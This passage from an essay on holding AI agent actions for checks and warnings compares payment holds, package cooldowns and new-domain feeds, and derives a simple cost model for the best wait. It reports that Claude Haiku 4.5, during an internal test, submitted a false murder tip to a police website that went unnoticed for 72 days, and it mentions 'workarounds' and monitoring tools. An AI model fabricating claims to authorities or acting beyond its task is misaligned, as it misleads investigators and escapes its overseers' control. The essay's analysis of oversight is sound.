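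How serious these objections are depends on who gives the warning. Socket's detection within six minutes suggests automated scanning, which doesn't need anyone to install the package. But somebody found the malicious code in xz after about five weeks because they noticed that a system was running slowly. If everyone had waited longer, that discovery might have come later too. Paterson prefers upload queues, in which the registry would hold new releases before anyone could install them. Scanners could examine releases in the queue, although this wouldn't help with flaws that appear only in use.

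A hold on most agent actions is less likely to bring a warning from outsiders than a hold on a new package. Thousands of projects may be about to install the same malicious version, so one warning can protect them all, but only the building firm is about to pay this invoice. If the thief had sent forged invoices with the same account number to fifty firms, another victim might report the account within a day, but the firm can't count on that.

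### Newly observed domains

Spammers often register new domains. In a DomainTools article, Joe St. Sauver of the security company Farsight describes a feed of domains that Farsight has only just observed. Customers of the feed can ignore mail from these domains for anywhere from a few minutes to 24 hours while reputation services decide whether the domains are trustworthy.

Some spammers may try to use a domain before the feed lists it. St. Sauver recommends greylisting to counter this, but warns that greylisting can also delay mail from established senders, whereas the feed affects only new domains. The article promotes Farsight's product and reports no measured effect.

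An agent's system could use a domain's age in a similar way. Suppose the altered invoice had come from an address one letter different from the timber merchant's, at a domain the thief registered that morning. The domain's age would be a good reason to hold the payment. But waiting 24 hours for a reputation service to flag the domain might achieve nothing, because the service may never detect a domain used to cheat only one firm.

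| Case | Usual or maximum wait | Who can learn something | What they can do | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect UK payment | Four business days at most | The bank, by asking the customer or others | Refuse the payment | None in the 2024 descriptions |
| New package version | Often seven days | Security companies and other users | Report it, so that the registry removes it | Eight of ten past attacks lasted under a week |
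| New domain | Minutes to 24 hours | Reputation services | List the domain as harmful | None in the seller's article |

### A false tip that nobody was watching for

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday, 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the site's tip form and claimed to have seen someone near the scene.

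The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, although the police did not explain why. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

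Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models had done. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later covered other tests in which Claude could reach the internet (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

A short hold that notified nobody would probably not have helped. If the software had stored the form for a day, it would most likely have sent the same text at 11:27 on Sunday night. If warnings arrived at a constant rate and took 72 days on average, the chance of one arriving during a 24-hour hold would have been about 1.4%. A rate can't be established from one case, but the true chance could be far from 1.4% and still be small.

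Notifying somebody might not have been enough either, because a one-hour cancellation window would have closed at 12:27 a.m. on Sunday, when the right person at Anthropic may well have been asleep.

A reader who knew that an AI model had written the tip could have rejected it in seconds, because it claimed to remember a person in a particular street and a language model has no such memory. An automated reviewer that checked the tip only against the task's instructions might still have allowed it. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions".

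Shi and DiFranzo argue that the ability to observe an agent can become a substitute for accountability. In their audit of 63 papers and documents, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only one clearly showed how an affected person could challenge an action. Anthropic had a record of the tip throughout those 72 days, but the police had no reason to look for it.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the tools blocked every case it had described. This is encouraging, but unfamiliar cases would be a harder test than ones the company already knew about.

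### A simple model of the best wait

A small calculation can show how a good check, a fast warning and a costly delay affect the length of a hold. The model here is an illustration, devised for this comparison and not tested on real agents. It uses these quantities:

- p is the probability that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful action runs.
- r is the share of harmful actions that the second check catches.
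- λ (lambda) is the rate at which warnings about a harmful action arrive, per hour.
- c is the cost of each hour of delay.
- k is the fixed cost of the check.
- T is the length of the hold in hours.

Without a hold, the expected loss is pL. With one, a harmful action runs only if the check misses it and no warning arrives in time. The check misses a share 1 − r. If warnings arrive at a constant rate, the chance that none has arrived after T hours is e^(−λT). The value of the hold is the loss it prevents, minus the cost of the delay and the check:

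```
V(T) = pL[1 − (1 − r)e^(−λT)] − cT − k
```

To find the best length, compare what one more hour would save with what it would cost. The saving shrinks as the hold goes on, because a warning that was going to come has probably come already. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

```
pL(1 − r)λe^(−λT) = c

e^(λT) = pL(1 − r)λ / c

T* = ln(pL(1 − r)λ / c) / λ
```

If T* is negative, even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero. The fixed cost k does not affect how long the hold should last, only whether it is worth having. If V(T*) is negative, the firm would do better to let the action run without a hold.

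Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and each harmful action would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $50 per action. Suppose also that a warning takes ten hours on average to arrive (λ = 0.1) and that each hour of delay costs $1. The two values used for r, 13.6% for the human testers and 89% for the classifier, are catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. They only illustrate the formula, and the rates for payments or messages may be quite different.

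With the weaker check, pL(1 − r)λ/c is 50 × 0.864 × 0.1 = 4.32. Its natural logarithm is about 1.46, and dividing by 0.1 gives a best wait of about 14.6 hours. With the stronger check, the expression is 50 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.55. Its logarithm is negative, so the best wait is zero and the system should release the action as soon as it passes the check.

Without a wait, the weaker check is worth $6.80 per action before its fixed cost, and a 14.6-hour wait raises this to $25.37. The stronger check is worth $44.50 without a wait, and adding the same 14.6 hours would reduce its value to $34.09. In this example, the firm would gain more from a better check than from a longer hold, as long as the better check cost at most $19 more per action.

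The speed of warnings matters as much as the quality of the check. In this table, the check is always the weaker one, and only the average time until a warning varies.

| Average time to a warning | Best wait | Value added by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.8 hours | $38.43 |
| 10 hours | 14.6 hours | $18.57 |
| 20 hours | 15.4 hours | $7.80 |
| 40 hours | 3.1 hours | $0.12 |
| 50 hours | None | $0 |

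A short hold is enough to receive most warnings if they arrive quickly. Slower warnings justify a longer hold, but if they take more than about 43 hours to arrive on average, the delay does more harm than it prevents. If nobody is looking, λ is zero and waiting has no value, however large the possible loss.

The best wait increases slowly with risk. Doubling the loss to $100,000 adds about seven hours. If the firm held only suspicious actions, as UK banks must, the probability of harm might be one in ten instead of one in a thousand, and the best wait with the weaker check would be about 61 hours.

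### Where the model is too simple

The model leaves out false alarms, which Anthropic did not report for either the testers or the classifier, so the example can't show which check would be better overall. False warnings would also matter, because a longer hold gives people more time to cancel a genuine payment by mistake.

The formula also treats the second check as immediate. In practice the clerk may not reach the timber merchant until 11:20, so the hold has to last at least until then. T* is the extra time after the check, during which a warning might arrive from somewhere else.

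The model also assumes that warnings are independent of the check. A carefully forged invoice might fool both the clerk and the colleague who could have raised the alarm, so the actions that pass the check may also be the least likely to produce a warning. If so, the model overstates the benefit of waiting. Two further assumptions are that every warning reaches someone who can cancel in time and that cancelling prevents the whole loss.

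Warnings rarely arrive at a constant rate either. In the 2020 review of malicious packages, they took 209 days on average. At a constant rate, the median would have been about 145 days, but it was 67. Some packages were discovered fairly soon and others survived for years, so waiting longer would have brought less and less benefit.

The rate also depends on the time of day and the day of the week. A four-hour cancellation window could be ample on a Tuesday morning but may close before anyone reads the notice if it opens at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The UK rule counts business days, which makes sense when the bank has to reach people at work. A firm could count only the hours when somebody is on duty, or have the system cancel the action if nobody has opened the notice.

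### When the delay itself does harm

In the formula, every hour of delay does the same harm, but many real delays do almost no harm until a deadline and then a great deal. If the timber merchant's invoice is due in 30 days, a day's hold will hardly matter, but St. Sauver notes that a password-reset message that arrives after fifteen minutes can already be a nuisance. When there is a deadline, the firm should schedule the check early enough to leave time for the action.

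Security updates are harder because, once a serious flaw becomes public, attackers can use it until the fix is installed. A developer who waits a week before installing any new version also waits a week for fixes, which is one of insanitybit's main objections to cooldowns. Heffner recommends installing urgent fixes immediately and waiting on ordinary new releases.

In the model, the best wait is also zero if delay is expensive enough. Suppose each hour without a fix carries a one-in-2,000 chance of a $50,000 loss, so an hour of delay costs $25 on average. With the weaker check and the other figures unchanged, waiting stops being worthwhile once an hour costs more than $4.32. A quick check could still be worth doing before the update runs.

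However, attackers can exploit an exemption for urgent actions. As insanitybit points out, someone who has compromised a package could publish a malicious version and then register a security flaw in the previous one, so that people rush to install the new one. A forged invoice can also create false urgency with a line such as "pay today or we stop deliveries". The agent should not treat that line as proof of urgency, because it comes from the document in doubt. The clerk can instead look up the due date in the original contract.

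If the deadline is real and the check can't finish in time, a safer partial action may be available. A company that can't yet trust an update could disconnect the vulnerable machine, if the company can manage without the machine for a few hours. The building firm could offer to pay the merchant's usual account instead of the new one. If the merchant has closed that account, the payment will probably come back and the invoice will be paid late, but the €18,400 won't have gone to a thief.
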